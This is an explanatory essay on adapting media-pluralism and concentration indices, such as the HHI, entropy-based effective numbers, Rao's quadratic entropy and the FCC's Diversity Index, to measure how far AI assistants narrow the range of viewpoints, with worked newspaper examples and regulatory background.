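# Using media pluralism metrics to measure the narrowing of viewpoints in AI assistants

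## What media regulators measure and why it might apply to AI assistants

Media pluralism metrics are numbers that regulators and researchers use to judge whether the public gets its news and opinion from many independent speakers or from a few. A typical metric weights each owner or outlet by its share of a market or audience and combines the weights into one figure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), for instance, is the sum of the squared market shares, so it rises as a market becomes more concentrated. Regulators have applied such metrics to newspapers, radio and television, for example when one media company wants to buy another.

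AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are products that use a language model to answer users in conversation. A growing number of people ask them about current events and disputed questions. If a few assistants supply a large share of the answers, and those answers are similar, the public may encounter a narrower range of views even if no newspaper closes. Media regulators already have tools for measuring this kind of narrowing, and people have long disputed what those tools leave out.

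### Why democracies limit media concentration

Voters see little of what governments and companies do directly, so they rely on the media for the facts and for the arguments on each side. Whoever controls most of the media in a place can therefore keep a story quiet or favour a candidate, and the audience may never notice. Ordinary competition law deals mainly with high prices and poor service. If two free newspapers merge their newsrooms, readers still pay nothing, but one group of editors now makes the choices that two groups used to make separately. Many democracies have therefore added rules for the media alone, such as caps on the number of broadcasting licences one company may hold.

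Karppinen's *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*, following earlier work by Philip Napoli, sets out the reasoning behind limits on media ownership. Legislators who limit ownership usually assume that concentration reduces the number of voices with access to the media, that more sources lead to more varied content, and that people who have more varied content to choose from will also consume a wider variety. Each assumption is a causal claim that could be false in a particular market. People have also long disagreed about whether the rules are necessary. Defenders of the free market expect competition to supply whatever variety audiences want, while critics answer that markets give some speakers far better access to the public than others.

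Karppinen points out that concern about media concentration makes sense only if news organisations hold real power over what reaches the public. The internet weakened the old gatekeepers, but gatekeeping continues because search engines and social media platforms also select in advance what a user sees. An assistant that condenses ten articles into one paragraph leaves out more than a search engine that lists all ten.

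Many writers use "pluralism" and "diversity" as synonyms, though "media diversity" is more common in American policy debates and "media pluralism" in European ones. Karppinen uses "diversity" to describe variety, such as a city having five newspapers or a newspaper quoting members of four parties. "Pluralism" is the judgement that such variety is valuable, together with some account of why democracy needs it. People disagree about why democracy needs variety, and counting newspapers cannot settle that disagreement.

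### Owners, sources, content and exposure

Napoli's classification, which Karppinen calls one of the most frequently cited, distinguishes source diversity, content diversity and exposure diversity. Napoli places ownership under source diversity, but treating ownership separately is clearer because one owner can run many outlets.

Diversity of owners concerns who controls the outlets, and diversity of sources concerns which outlets or websites information comes from. If one company buys all three newspapers in a town, the town still has three sources but only one owner. The number of sources also does not determine the number of viewpoints, because two outlets can take the same position on a question that people reasonably dispute, and one outlet can publish several positions.

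Diversity of content concerns the topics, facts and viewpoints that outlets publish. If ten newspapers print the same news-agency report of a strike, and it quotes the employer but not the union, readers have ten sources but only one account. Diversity of exposure concerns what people take in. A household may receive hundreds of television channels but watch only one evening bulletin. The gap between supply and exposure has become a larger worry online, because personalized recommendations could narrow what each person sees while the total supply grows.

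External pluralism is variety that comes from differences between independent outlets. A city with a conservative daily and a socialist daily has it, even if neither paper ever prints anything in favour of the other side. Internal pluralism is variety within a single outlet's output, as when a public broadcaster invites a conservative and a socialist economist onto the same programme. The difference matters most to people who use only one outlet. A loyal reader of the conservative daily gains nothing directly from the socialist one, whereas every viewer of the programme hears both economists.

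### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is to follow a given text. The assistant picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a very large collection of text, then training it further to favour the kinds of answer they want. Since the assistant usually picks each fragment partly at random, the same question can lead to different wording and sometimes to a different position.

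An assistant can answer a question, such as whether a city should cap rents, from its training alone. Neither the user nor a researcher can then trace its argument to particular outlets. The assistant may instead search the web first if the question needs recent or precise information, or if the user asks for outside documents. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The assistant turns the user's question into one or more search queries, often sends them to an existing search engine, and receives ranked lists of results. It may reorder the results by its own criteria, and it writes a single text based on those it selects.

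A search engine gives users a ranked list and lets them choose what to open, while an assistant gives them finished prose, whose citations may be indirect, inconsistent or absent. Variety can therefore be lost both when the assistant selects sources and when it merges them. Kerche and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models reduced the several perspectives in a set of documents to one viewpoint. An answer could cite six outlets and still express a single opinion, much as ten newspapers can carry the same agency report.

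Homogenization is a loss of variety in answers, and it can occur within one model or across models. If a researcher asks one model a hundred times whether a city should cap rents, and nearly every answer advises against it for the same reasons, the homogenization is within that model. It is across models if ten models from different developers all lean the same way on the question.

Within-model and between-model diversity can differ. Suppose Model A always favours the cap and Model B always opposes it. Neither has any within-model diversity on this question, but between-model diversity, the difference between the two models, is as large as it can be. Now suppose each model favours the cap in half of its answers and opposes it in the other half. Within-model diversity is high, and between-model diversity is zero. If both models give equally many answers, the pooled diversity, or the variety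 of all the answers taken together, is the same in both cases, because half the answers favour the cap and half oppose it. Someone who measured only pooled diversity could not tell the two cases apart.

The first pair resembles the conservative and socialist dailies, so it parallels external pluralism. The parallel with internal pluralism is looser. If a model changes sides at random, each user still sees only one side unless they ask again. Every user sees both sides if the model sets them out in every answer, but its hundred answers may then be almost identical.

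### Why the comparison arises now

A growing minority of people get news from AI assistants. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of respondents in a year in an international survey. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Among age groups, use was highest in the youngest, at 17%, compared with 5% in the oldest. It was also high among the most intensive news consumers (18%), who presumably have other places to hear a different view.

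Ofcom's *News Report 2026*, published in September by the British communications regulator, found that 21% of adults use AI tools for news. The share was 37% among people aged 25 to 34, and ChatGPT alone reached 13% of all respondents. The overall figure looks higher than the Reuters Institute's, but Ofcom asked about the past month rather than a week and defined news broadly enough to include items that people come across by chance. Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults and had never asked about AI before, as Ponsford (2026) notes in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, so the survey can't show a trend. Ofcom groups AI tools with search engines, social media and other online intermediaries, which 73% of adults use for news, but only 5% rely on intermediaries alone.

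News is also a small part of what people ask about. In the nine-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). The 2025 figure was 24%, but that survey covered six countries, so the two figures may not be comparable. A person who asks an assistant about rent caps, diets or immigration may not think of the answer as news, in which case a survey of news use would miss it.

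Assistants are nowhere near as dominant as a leading broadcaster by these numbers. The stronger reason for attention is that people use them to interpret the news as well as to get it. When the Reuters Institute asked chatbot users in 45 markets what they do with news, 42% said they ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask how reliable a source is.

Few people click through from a chatbot to the original article, mainly because few people use chatbots for news. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Those percentages include people who never use the service in question, and only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. The figures imply that about four in nine of those chatbot users often click through, if their own reports are accurate.

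The other development is legal. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine. This places ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on the duties of online services. The tier applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which require it to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, electoral processes and public security.

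In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that Article 34(1)(b) of the Act mentions media pluralism. They conclude that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects and cites sources and how this affects publishers' visibility. This is the interpretation of two specialists in technology law and policy, and the Commission has not yet shown how it will apply the duty to an assistant. Its announcement does not mention media pluralism, include an index of it, or set a minimum level of variety.

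It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. According to Euronews, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users' questions, including by searching the web. The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine stress that most people experience ChatGPT through the chat interface, which does not necessarily search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If that interpretation is rejected, the assessment might largely exclude answers generated from training alone, for which no list of sources exists.

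Under Article 40 of the Act, designation also lets researchers vetted by the authorities request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and gives other researchers a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using the provision for vetted researchers to investigate whether AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, harm media pluralism by drawing clicks away from news sites. Researchers who obtain such data will have to decide what to calculate from it.

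### The argument for borrowing the metrics

Media regulators have indices that measure pluralism using facts about who supplies the public with news. AI assistants now supply some of that news, along with answers to many other disputed questions. Researchers could therefore apply the same indices to assistants to find out whether their answers have become too alike.

This conclusion rests on five premises. In a hypothetical study that illustrates them, a researcher asks several assistants a thousand questions about housing policy and records every outlet that the answers cite.

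1. Researchers can count the right units. A media regulator counts owners, newspapers or channels. For assistants the candidates include developers, models, cited outlets, separate claims and whole viewpoints. The housing researcher has chosen outlets, and must be able to tell where one outlet ends and the next begins.

2. Researchers can weight the units by importance. A national broadcaster matters more than a village newsletter, so regulators use circulation, audience or time spent. The housing researcher might give more weight to an outlet that appears in many answers, or to answers from an assistant with many users.

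3. Variety in what they count tracks variety of viewpoints. When the assistants draw on more outlets, or draw on them more evenly, their answers should also contain a wider range of positions on housing.

4. A baseline shows when variety is too low. A baseline is a reference level of diversity against which a measured level counts as narrow or broad. The housing researcher could compare the assistants with a search engine given the same questions, with articles that people wrote on the same subject, or with the assistants' own answers a year earlier.

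5. The number serves a stated idea of pluralism. Someone who wants to keep any one company from gaining too much influence over opinion needs a different figure from someone who wants the answers to reflect the balance of opinion among citizens, or to give every serious position equal room.

Counting and weighting produce a number, but it measures viewpoints only if outlets are linked to positions. Without that link, the housing researcher knows how assistants distribute their citations but not whether users hear more than one side on rent caps. The researcher also needs a baseline to conclude that variety is low, and an idea of pluralism to give a regulator a reason to act on that finding. A reader can therefore accept every figure in such a study and still reject the conclusion that assistants are narrowing public debate.

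## How concentration and diversity indices work

Concentration and diversity indices turn a list of shares into a single number. Suppose a town has three daily newspapers and each reader takes only one. The *Courier* has 50% of the readers, the *Herald* has 30% and the *Echo* has 20%. The arithmetic would be the same if these were the shares of an assistant's citations that go to three outlets, or the shares of one model's answers that take three positions on rent caps.

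### Concentration ratios and the HHI

The simplest index is the concentration ratio, which adds up the shares of the largest few firms:

CR(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

Here p₁ is the share of the largest firm, p₂ the share of the next largest, and k the number of firms the analyst chooses to include. In the town, CR(1) is 50% and CR(2) is 80%. Analysts of larger markets have traditionally used the four-firm ratio, CR(4).

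A concentration ratio does not show how the top firms divide their combined share. CR(4) is 80% both in a market where four firms have 20% each and in one where the largest firm has 65% and the next three have 5% each.

The HHI avoids this problem because it squares each share:

HHI = Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of firm i, and Σ means "add up over all the firms". For the three newspapers, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Regulators usually write the shares as percentages, which gives 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. On that scale, a single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and a market of many small firms of similar size scores close to zero, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). If four more firms with 5% each make up the rest of each imaginary market, the even one has an HHI of 1,700 and the lopsided one has 4,400.

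The HHI is also the probability that two of the town's readers, picked at random, take the same paper, which here is 0.38. (This allows the same reader to be picked twice, which hardly matters in a large town.) Squaring the shares gives large ones more weight, so the *Courier*, with half the readers, contributes about two thirds of the HHI.

### Entropy and effective numbers

Shannon entropy comes from information theory. It measures how uncertain someone would be about which paper a randomly chosen reader takes:

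H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the minus sign makes the result positive because the logarithm of a fraction is negative. If everyone reads the same paper, there is no uncertainty and H is zero. For the three newspapers, H is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03. Entropy rises as variety increases, whereas the HHI falls.

Differences in entropy are easy to misread. Suppose a neighbouring town of the same size has three different newspapers, also with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the two towns merge. The new town has six papers with shares of 25, 15, 10, 25, 15 and 10 percent. Most people would say that its press is twice as diverse, but entropy rises only from 1.03 to 1.72, or by 67%. Doubling the variety in this way always adds ln 2, about 0.69, so the percentage increase depends on the starting value. If entropy started at 5, the same doubling would raise it by 14%.

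Ecologists had this difficulty when they compared species diversity in different places. In 2006, Lou Jost proposed converting each index into an effective number, which is the number of equally common items that would give the same index value. *Diversity as effective numbers* (Lefcheck, 2012) explains the method. For entropy, the conversion is exp(H), which many researchers call Hill-Shannon diversity. For the HHI, it is 1/HHI. The three newspapers have an effective number of 2.80 by entropy and 2.63 by the HHI, so their readership is a little less diverse than if each had a third of the readers.

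After the towns merge, the effective numbers are 5.60 and 5.26, exactly double. Lefcheck calls this the doubling property. Its general form is the replication principle. If several groups of equal size have the same pattern of shares and no items in common, pooling them multiplies the effective number by the number of groups. This principle is why a researcher can say that one system is twice as diverse as another.

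In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) chose Hill-Shannon diversity partly for this reason when they measured the variety of factual claims in language models' answers. They considered counting distinct claims, but a count gives equal weight to a claim that appears in every answer and one that appears once. They rejected raw entropy because its logarithmic scale prevents meaningful comparisons between settings.

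The simple count, Hill-Shannon diversity and 1/HHI all belong to one family, the Hill numbers:

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The researcher chooses q, which controls how much common items count relative to rare ones. At q = 0, every share becomes 1, so the result is the number of items, 3. At q = 1, the formula would divide by zero, but as q approaches 1, the result approaches exp(H), or 2.80. At q = 2, the result is 1/HHI, or 2.63. As q grows without limit, only the largest share matters, and the result approaches 1/0.5 = 2.

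Roswell, in *How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?*, describes an effective number as an average rarity, where a newspaper's rarity is 1 divided by its share. Changing q changes only the kind of average used. The *Courier* has a rarity of 2, the *Herald* 3.33 and the *Echo* 5. The ordinary average of these values across all readers is 3. The geometric mean, which is less affected by high values, is 2.80, and the harmonic mean, which is affected even less, is 2.63.

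Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) write that the researcher must choose how sensitive the metric should be to rare and common species. Statistics can't determine which value of q is right. Someone who fears that one newspaper proprietor will dominate has reason to choose a high q, while someone who cares whether small dissenting papers survive has reason to choose a low one.

### Different distributions can have the same index value

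In another town, the leading newspaper has 60% of the readers and eight small ones have 5% each. The HHI is 0.36 + 8 × 0.0025 = 0.38, the same as in the town with three papers.

| Measure | Shares of 50, 30 and 20 | Share of 60 and eight shares of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers (q = 0) | 3 | 9 |
| Effective number by entropy (q = 1) | 2.80 | 4.50 |
| Effective number by HHI (q = 2) | 2.63 | 2.63 |
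| 1 / largest share (q without limit) | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Four-firm ratio | 100% | 75% |

A regulator who looked only at the HHI would see no difference between the towns. The nine-paper town is much more diverse when measured by entropy, but less diverse when measured by the leading paper's share. Newman and Peres-Neto describe the same problem for a conservation biologist who can protect only one of two communities of species, since which one is more diverse depends on the metric.

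It helps to report the Hill numbers for several values of q. If one system scores higher at all of them, its lead does not depend on which value is used. If the ranking reverses, as it does here, calling one of the towns more diverse involves a judgement about how much small papers matter.

The same thing can happen with an assistant. Suppose it gives one answer 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly among eight alternatives. Its entropy is fairly high, but a person who asks once will probably get the dominant answer, and only about one user in twenty will get any given alternative.

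### Near-duplicates and Rao's quadratic entropy

The HHI and the Hill numbers treat any two newspapers as either the same item or completely different ones. Suppose the *Courier* and the *Herald* start sharing a newsroom and print almost identical articles. If the analyst still counts them as two papers, the HHI stays at 0.38 and the effective number at 2.63. If the analyst counts them as one paper with 80% of the readers, the HHI rises to 0.68 and the effective number falls to 1.47. Neither result reflects that the two papers are similar but not identical.

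Rao's quadratic entropy replaces this yes-or-no decision with a degree of difference:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between items i and j, from 0 for identical items to 1 for completely different ones. The double sum covers every pair in both orders. Q is the average dissimilarity between two items drawn at random. If all three newspapers are completely different, Q equals the chance that two readers chosen at random read different papers, which is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

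Now set the dissimilarity between the *Courier* and the *Herald* at 0.1 and leave the others at 1. The contributions are:

- *Courier* and *Herald*: 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03
- *Courier* and *Echo*: 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.20
- *Herald* and *Echo*: 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.12

The factor of 2 appears because either paper can come up first. The total falls from 0.62 to 0.35, close to the 0.32 that would result if the *Courier* and the *Herald* were one paper. When dissimilarities are between 0 and 1, the formula 1/(1 − Q) converts the result into an effective number, which drops from 2.63 to 1.54.

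This is attractive for studying assistants because language models can easily produce many paraphrases of one argument, and several cited outlets can carry the same agency report. But Q is only as good as the dissimilarities used to calculate it, and a researcher has to decide, or let software decide, how different two texts are. "The city should cap rents" and "The city should not cap rents" share nearly all their words, so a measure based on wording could treat them as near-duplicates.

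Rao's entropy (Q) can also rise when a viewpoint that lies between others disappears. Suppose left, centre and right positions each fill a third of the answers. If left and right have a dissimilarity of 1 and the centre is 0.5 from both, Q is 0.44. If the centre disappears and left and right take half the answers each, Q rises to 0.50, even though people hear one fewer viewpoint. Someone who relied on Q alone would rate a polarized debate as more diverse than one that also included the centre. The plain count of viewpoints would show the loss, so it is best to report it alongside Q.

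### Why sample size matters

A regulator can usually list all of a town's newspapers, but nobody can list every answer an assistant could give. Researchers therefore have to sample answers, and a small sample misses more of the range when answers vary widely than when they are mostly alike.

Suppose Model A has five arguments about rent caps and Model B has a hundred, and each answer makes one of the model's arguments, all equally likely. Model B is 20 times as diverse. If a researcher asks each model 20 times, the answers will on average contain 4.9 different arguments from Model A and 18.2 from Model B, so Model B looks less than four times as diverse. With 200 answers each, the averages are 5.0 and 86.6, and Model B looks about 17 times as diverse. Asking both models equally often favours the narrower one, because the researcher soon finds all of Model A's arguments but keeps discovering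 new ones from Model B.

A better comparison uses sample coverage, the fraction of a full distribution that the sample has captured. If a sample contains four of Model A's five equally common arguments, its coverage is 80%. Researchers don't know the full distribution, so they estimate coverage from the rarest items in the sample. Wright and colleagues use an estimator that Anne Chao and Lou Jost published in 2012:

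V = 1 − (f₁/n) × [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

V is the estimated coverage, n is the number of observations in the sample, f₁ is the number of items that appear exactly once, and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. The estimate depends mainly on f₁/n. If most of the arguments have appeared only once, the next answer will probably contain a new one, which means much of the distribution is still unseen. The expression in square brackets is a correction that is often close to 1.

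For example, 16 arguments might appear once and two might appear twice in 20 answers from Model B. Then f₁/n is 0.8, the bracket is about 0.99, and the estimated coverage is 21%. The true coverage is 18%, because the researcher has seen 18 of Model B's 100 equally common arguments. If Model A's five arguments appear six, five, four, three and two times in 20 answers, none appears only once, so the estimated coverage is 100%.

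The researcher then uses rarefaction to make the samples comparable, discarding observations at random from the better-covered samples until all have the same coverage. On average, 200 answers from Model B cover 87% of its distribution, and nine answers from Model A cover 87% of its own. These samples contain about 87 arguments from Model B and 4.3 from Model A, which restores the true ratio of 20. The match is this close because the arguments are equally common within each model, and real answers are less regular. Still, Roswell and colleagues conclude from their ecological work that samples of equal coverage give more robust results than samples of equal effort or traditional rarefaction, which cuts every sample to the same number of observations.

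Wright and colleagues estimate each model's coverage on a topic and cut all the samples to the lowest coverage level. One poorly covered model therefore determines how much data researchers must discard from the others, and at low coverage the comparison depends mainly on the most common claims. The coverage estimate also depends on grouping claims correctly. If software fails to recognise that two sentences make the same claim, it wrongly counts them as separate claims that each appear once, which lowers the estimated coverage and raises the apparent diversity.

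Sample coverage of 100% for Model A means that the researcher has seen all five of its arguments. It doesn't measure how many of the public's viewpoints the model represents, because people may hold many others that Model A never mentions.

### The merger thresholds and their origin

Judging whether 3,800 is too high requires a benchmark beyond these calculations, and the best-known one comes from US competition law. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines, issued jointly by the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), classes a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger will substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can offer evidence to rebut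 this presumption.

When firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by that amount. If the *Herald* bought the *Echo*, the HHI would rise by 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points, from 3,800 to 5,000, which is far over the threshold. If a firm with 10% bought one with 5%, the HHI would rise by exactly 100 points, which is just within it.

The figure of 1,800 dates from the U.S. Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines*, which divided markets into three bands at HHI values of 1,000 and 1,800. The Department had studied firm sizes and found that these values corresponded roughly to four-firm ratios of 50% and 70%, so the thresholds were partly translated from an older index. It also explained them as effective numbers of firms, with a market below 1,000 equivalent to one with at least ten equal firms, and a market above 1,800 equivalent to one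 with no more than about six. The Department admitted that the exact divisions suggested more precision than the available economics could support, and that cases just above and just below a threshold raised comparable concerns.

The agencies raised the thresholds in 2010 and returned to the old ones in 2023. They cited experience and evidence since 2010, but the guideline does not describe that evidence. The 30% rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. The Court declined to name the smallest share that would pose a threat, but said that 30% clearly did.

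The 2023 merger guidelines remained in effect after the change of administration. Ferguson (2025), then the FTC's chairman, confirmed this in *Merger Guidelines*, a memorandum to FTC staff, and argued that businesses and courts need stable rules. The Antitrust Division of the U.S. Department of Justice also decided to use the guidelines "until further notice", and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, reports that they continue to shape merger review.

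Economists have questioned whether the level of the HHI should matter at all. Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, write that the basis of the 2010 thresholds remains unclear and that the thresholds were probably too lax. They studied whether a merged firm would harm consumers by raising prices on its own, without coordinating with rivals, and found support in both theory and data for looking only at the change in the HHI. The Department's original argument for considering the level was instead that firms can coordinate more easily when there are fewer of them.

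Neither argument concerns the range of opinion. The agencies chose the 1,800 threshold with market power in mind, so a researcher who found that an assistant's citations had an HHI of 1,900 could not call them "highly concentrated" in the guidelines' sense. The better-supported part of the merger test also requires a change in concentration, and a single measurement gives only the level. The researcher would need to measure a change, such as between two versions of the same assistant, and would still have to show that a change of 100 points matters for public debate.

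### Objections to the indices

*Measuring media concentration and diversity* (Just, 2009) quotes the economist William Shepherd's complaint that the HHI is "a pure number with virtually no real-world content". Few people could say what an HHI of 3,800 means, but it can be restated in plainer terms. The market is as concentrated as one with 2.63 equal firms, and two random customers have a 38% chance of using the same firm. Shepherd's objection is stronger if "content" means consequences, because neither figure shows whether prices will rise or a story will stay out of the papers. That takes separate evidence about the market.

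Concentration ratios have a different weakness, which is that they leave out the smaller firms. "Of the rest one learns nothing", as Jürgen Heinrich puts it in a passage that Just quotes. The four-firm ratio is 75% in the town with nine newspapers, and it would still be 75% if five hundred tiny newsletters shared the remaining quarter of the readers. Concentration ratios are still useful because they need data on only a few firms, anyone can understand them, and sometimes the question is how much the leaders control. The HHI covers the whole market but needs an at least approximate share for every firm, though missing data on very small firms hardly affects the result. Where shares are hard to measure, the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC may count the significant competitors instead, and a researcher without usage data for assistants might have to do the same.

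Both indices can also miss power that extends across markets. If the owner of the *Courier* buys the town's only television station, neither the newspaper HHI nor the newspaper concentration ratio changes. Just cites William Dugger's warning that concentration ratios overlook conglomerates of this kind. An analyst can combine the media into one market and add up each owner's shares before squaring, as the US communications regulator did in 2003 when it adapted the HHI. The analyst must then decide how much a television viewer counts relative to a newspaper reader.

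The boundary of the market can change the result more than the choice of index. Suppose an analyst counts five local radio stations as competitors of the three newspapers, and that the papers together hold half of this wider market and each station holds 10%. The HHI falls from 3,800 to 1,450, and the town is no longer highly concentrated by the US standard, although nobody's reading or listening has changed. Competition authorities use a price test to draw the boundary. In the U.S. Department of Justice's 1982 version, they imagine a single seller that raises its price by 5%, ask how many buyers would switch to something else, and widen the market until the increase would be profitable. According to Just, such tests are hard to apply to media companies because they do not usually set prices at a competitive level. The test is also hard to apply to a free assistant, which has no price to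 raise.

Iosifidis (2010), in *Pluralism and Concentration of Media Ownership*, argues that concentration ratios and the HHI are inappropriate for the media because they measure economic power and leave out the media's role in culture and politics. This objection applies mainly to shares of revenue or sales, and the formulas can use audience shares just as well. Iosifidis anticipates this reply, answering that an audience share is still a market share and that being exposed to a newspaper is different from being influenced by it. He also accepts that economic power affects the range of material on offer, so the same criteria could in principle be used for both.

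The HHI's squaring of shares is another difficulty. The Department of Justice defended it in 1982 by arguing that large firms probably matter more than in proportion to their size in any collusion. Newspapers might collude on advertising rates, but that is no reason to think that a paper with twice the readers has four times the effect on public opinion. Anyone who uses the HHI for viewpoints needs a different justification, for example that what matters is the chance that two citizens hear the same source. Someone without such a reason could equally well choose entropy, which would rank the nine-paper town well above the three-paper one.

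## The FCC's Diversity Index and the problem of weights

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations in the United States and limits how many of them one company may own. In 2003 it adapted the HHI into a measure of viewpoint concentration in local media, called the Diversity Index. A year later a court rejected the ownership limits that the FCC had derived from the index, largely because of how the FCC had weighted the outlets. Anyone who measures the variety of answers across several AI assistants must also decide how much weight to give each assistant.

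Since 1975 the FCC had banned companies from owning both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area. In 1996 Congress told it to review its ownership rules every two years and to repeal or change any that no longer served the public interest. Another appeals court had recently found that the FCC had not justified some of its limits. The FCC wanted to replace the blanket ban with limits that applied only where a merger would seriously narrow the range of views, so it needed a way to identify those places.

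The FCC began with an imaginary town about to vote on borrowing money for a sports stadium. The newspaper and the television stations favour the plan and ignore its opponents. A resident who also listens to the radio may still hear the opponents' views if someone else owns the radio station. The FCC concluded that different media can substitute for one another as sources of viewpoints, and that one index should therefore cover them all. It restricted the index to local news because it thought Americans already had plenty of national sources.

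The FCC also considered counting the owners. By that count, every merger removes exactly one voice from a town, whether the companies are large or small. With the HHI, the loss grows in proportion to each party's share, which the FCC wrote matched its beliefs about the effects of mergers. This is a reason to square the shares that has nothing to do with prices, but the FCC offered no evidence that influence over public debate multiplies in this way.

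### Building the index

To weight each medium, the FCC used a Nielsen Media Research survey of 3,136 households, which asked people which sources they had used for local news and current affairs in the past seven days. The FCC left out magazines, which accounted for 6.8% of the answers, and rescaled the rest to 100%. Television received a weight of 33.8%, newspapers 28.8%, radio 24.9% and the internet 12.5%. The FCC used a further question about newspapers to divide their share into 20.2% for dailies and 8.6% for weeklies.

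The FCC then divided each medium's weight equally among the outlets of that type in a market. With five television stations, each received a fifth of 33.8%, or 6.76%, however many people watched it. Next, the FCC added up the shares of all the outlets that belonged to one owner, across all media. Finally, it squared each owner's total and added the squares:

DI = Σₒ (Σₘ wₘ × nₒₘ / Nₘ)²

Here wₘ is the weight of medium m in percent, Nₘ is the number of outlets of that type in the market, and nₒₘ is the number that owner o controls. The inner sum gives an owner's total share, and the outer sum covers all owners.

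Suppose a town has five television stations, ten radio stations, two dailies and one weekly, all with different owners. The FCC counted two internet access providers in every market, the cable companies with 2.3% and the telephone companies with 10.2%.

| Medium | Weight (%) | Outlets | Share of each (%) | Points in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 33.8 | 5 | 6.76 | 228.5 |
| Radio | 24.9 | 10 | 2.49 | 62.0 |
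| Daily newspapers | 20.2 | 2 | 10.1 | 204.0 |
| Internet | 12.5 | 2 | 2.3 and 10.2 | 109.3 |
| Weekly newspapers | 8.6 | 1 | 8.6 | 74.0 |
| Total | 100 | | | 677.8 |

If one of the television stations buys one of the dailies, their combined share is 16.86%. Separately they contributed 6.76² + 10.1², or 147.7 points. Together they contribute 16.86², or 284.3 points. The merger therefore adds about 137 points, and the index rises from 678 to 814.

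The result depends heavily on the survey question. The FCC's weights count every mention equally, although the average respondent used about three media and probably relied on some more than others. Nielsen had also asked people for their single primary source, but the FCC did not use that question because it covered local and national news together. Weights based on those answers would have been 57.8% for television, 25.8% for newspapers, 10.3% for radio and 6.1% for the internet. With those weights, and the same division between dailies and weeklies, the merger would add about 210 points, roughly 50% more than with the FCC's weights.

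### From scores to ownership limits

The FCC calculated the index for a large sample of real markets. The average score fell from 1,707 in markets with one television station to 911 in those with five and 612 in those with twenty. The FCC also calculated how much various mergers would raise the index. Merging a newspaper with a television station in a five-station market added 223 points on average, more than in the invented town. Many of the real markets probably had only one daily newspaper, in which case the merger would add 273 points.

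The FCC derived its new limits from these figures. In markets with three or fewer television stations, no company could own more than one type of outlet (newspaper, television or radio). In markets with four to eight, the FCC allowed most combinations but prohibited a company from owning both a newspaper and two television stations. In markets with nine or more, it set no limit on owning different types of media.

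The FCC would not calculate an index score for individual mergers. Regulators would check only how many television stations the market had and how many outlets of each type the merged company would own. The FCC called the index "a blunt tool" that could describe typical markets but not particular ones. For example, the index assumed that every town had exactly one weekly newspaper.

### Why the court sent the limits back

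Consumer groups thought the new limits were too loose, media companies thought they were too strict, and both sides sued. In *Prometheus Radio Project vs. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the limits back to the FCC by two votes to one. In a case like this, judges ask whether the regulator's reasoning connects the evidence to the rule, and they leave the choice of policy to the regulator. The majority accepted the HHI as a starting point and agreed that the FCC could replace the blanket ban with some limits. It objected to the FCC's treatment of the internet, its use of equal shares and the way it had derived the limits from the scores.

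The FCC had given cable television no weight, even though 46.4% of people who got local news from television named cable as their source. When Nielsen asked which cable channels people had watched for news, only 6.1% of the answers mentioned a local cable news channel. The FCC suspected that many people had simply watched ordinary local stations through a cable connection. The majority saw the same problem with the internet. According to evidence the FCC had received, 62% of internet users got local news from newspapers' websites and 39% visited television stations' websites. A site that republishes a newspaper's reporting adds no independent viewpoint. The FCC's examples of online news, the Drudge Report and Salon, concentrated on national affairs.

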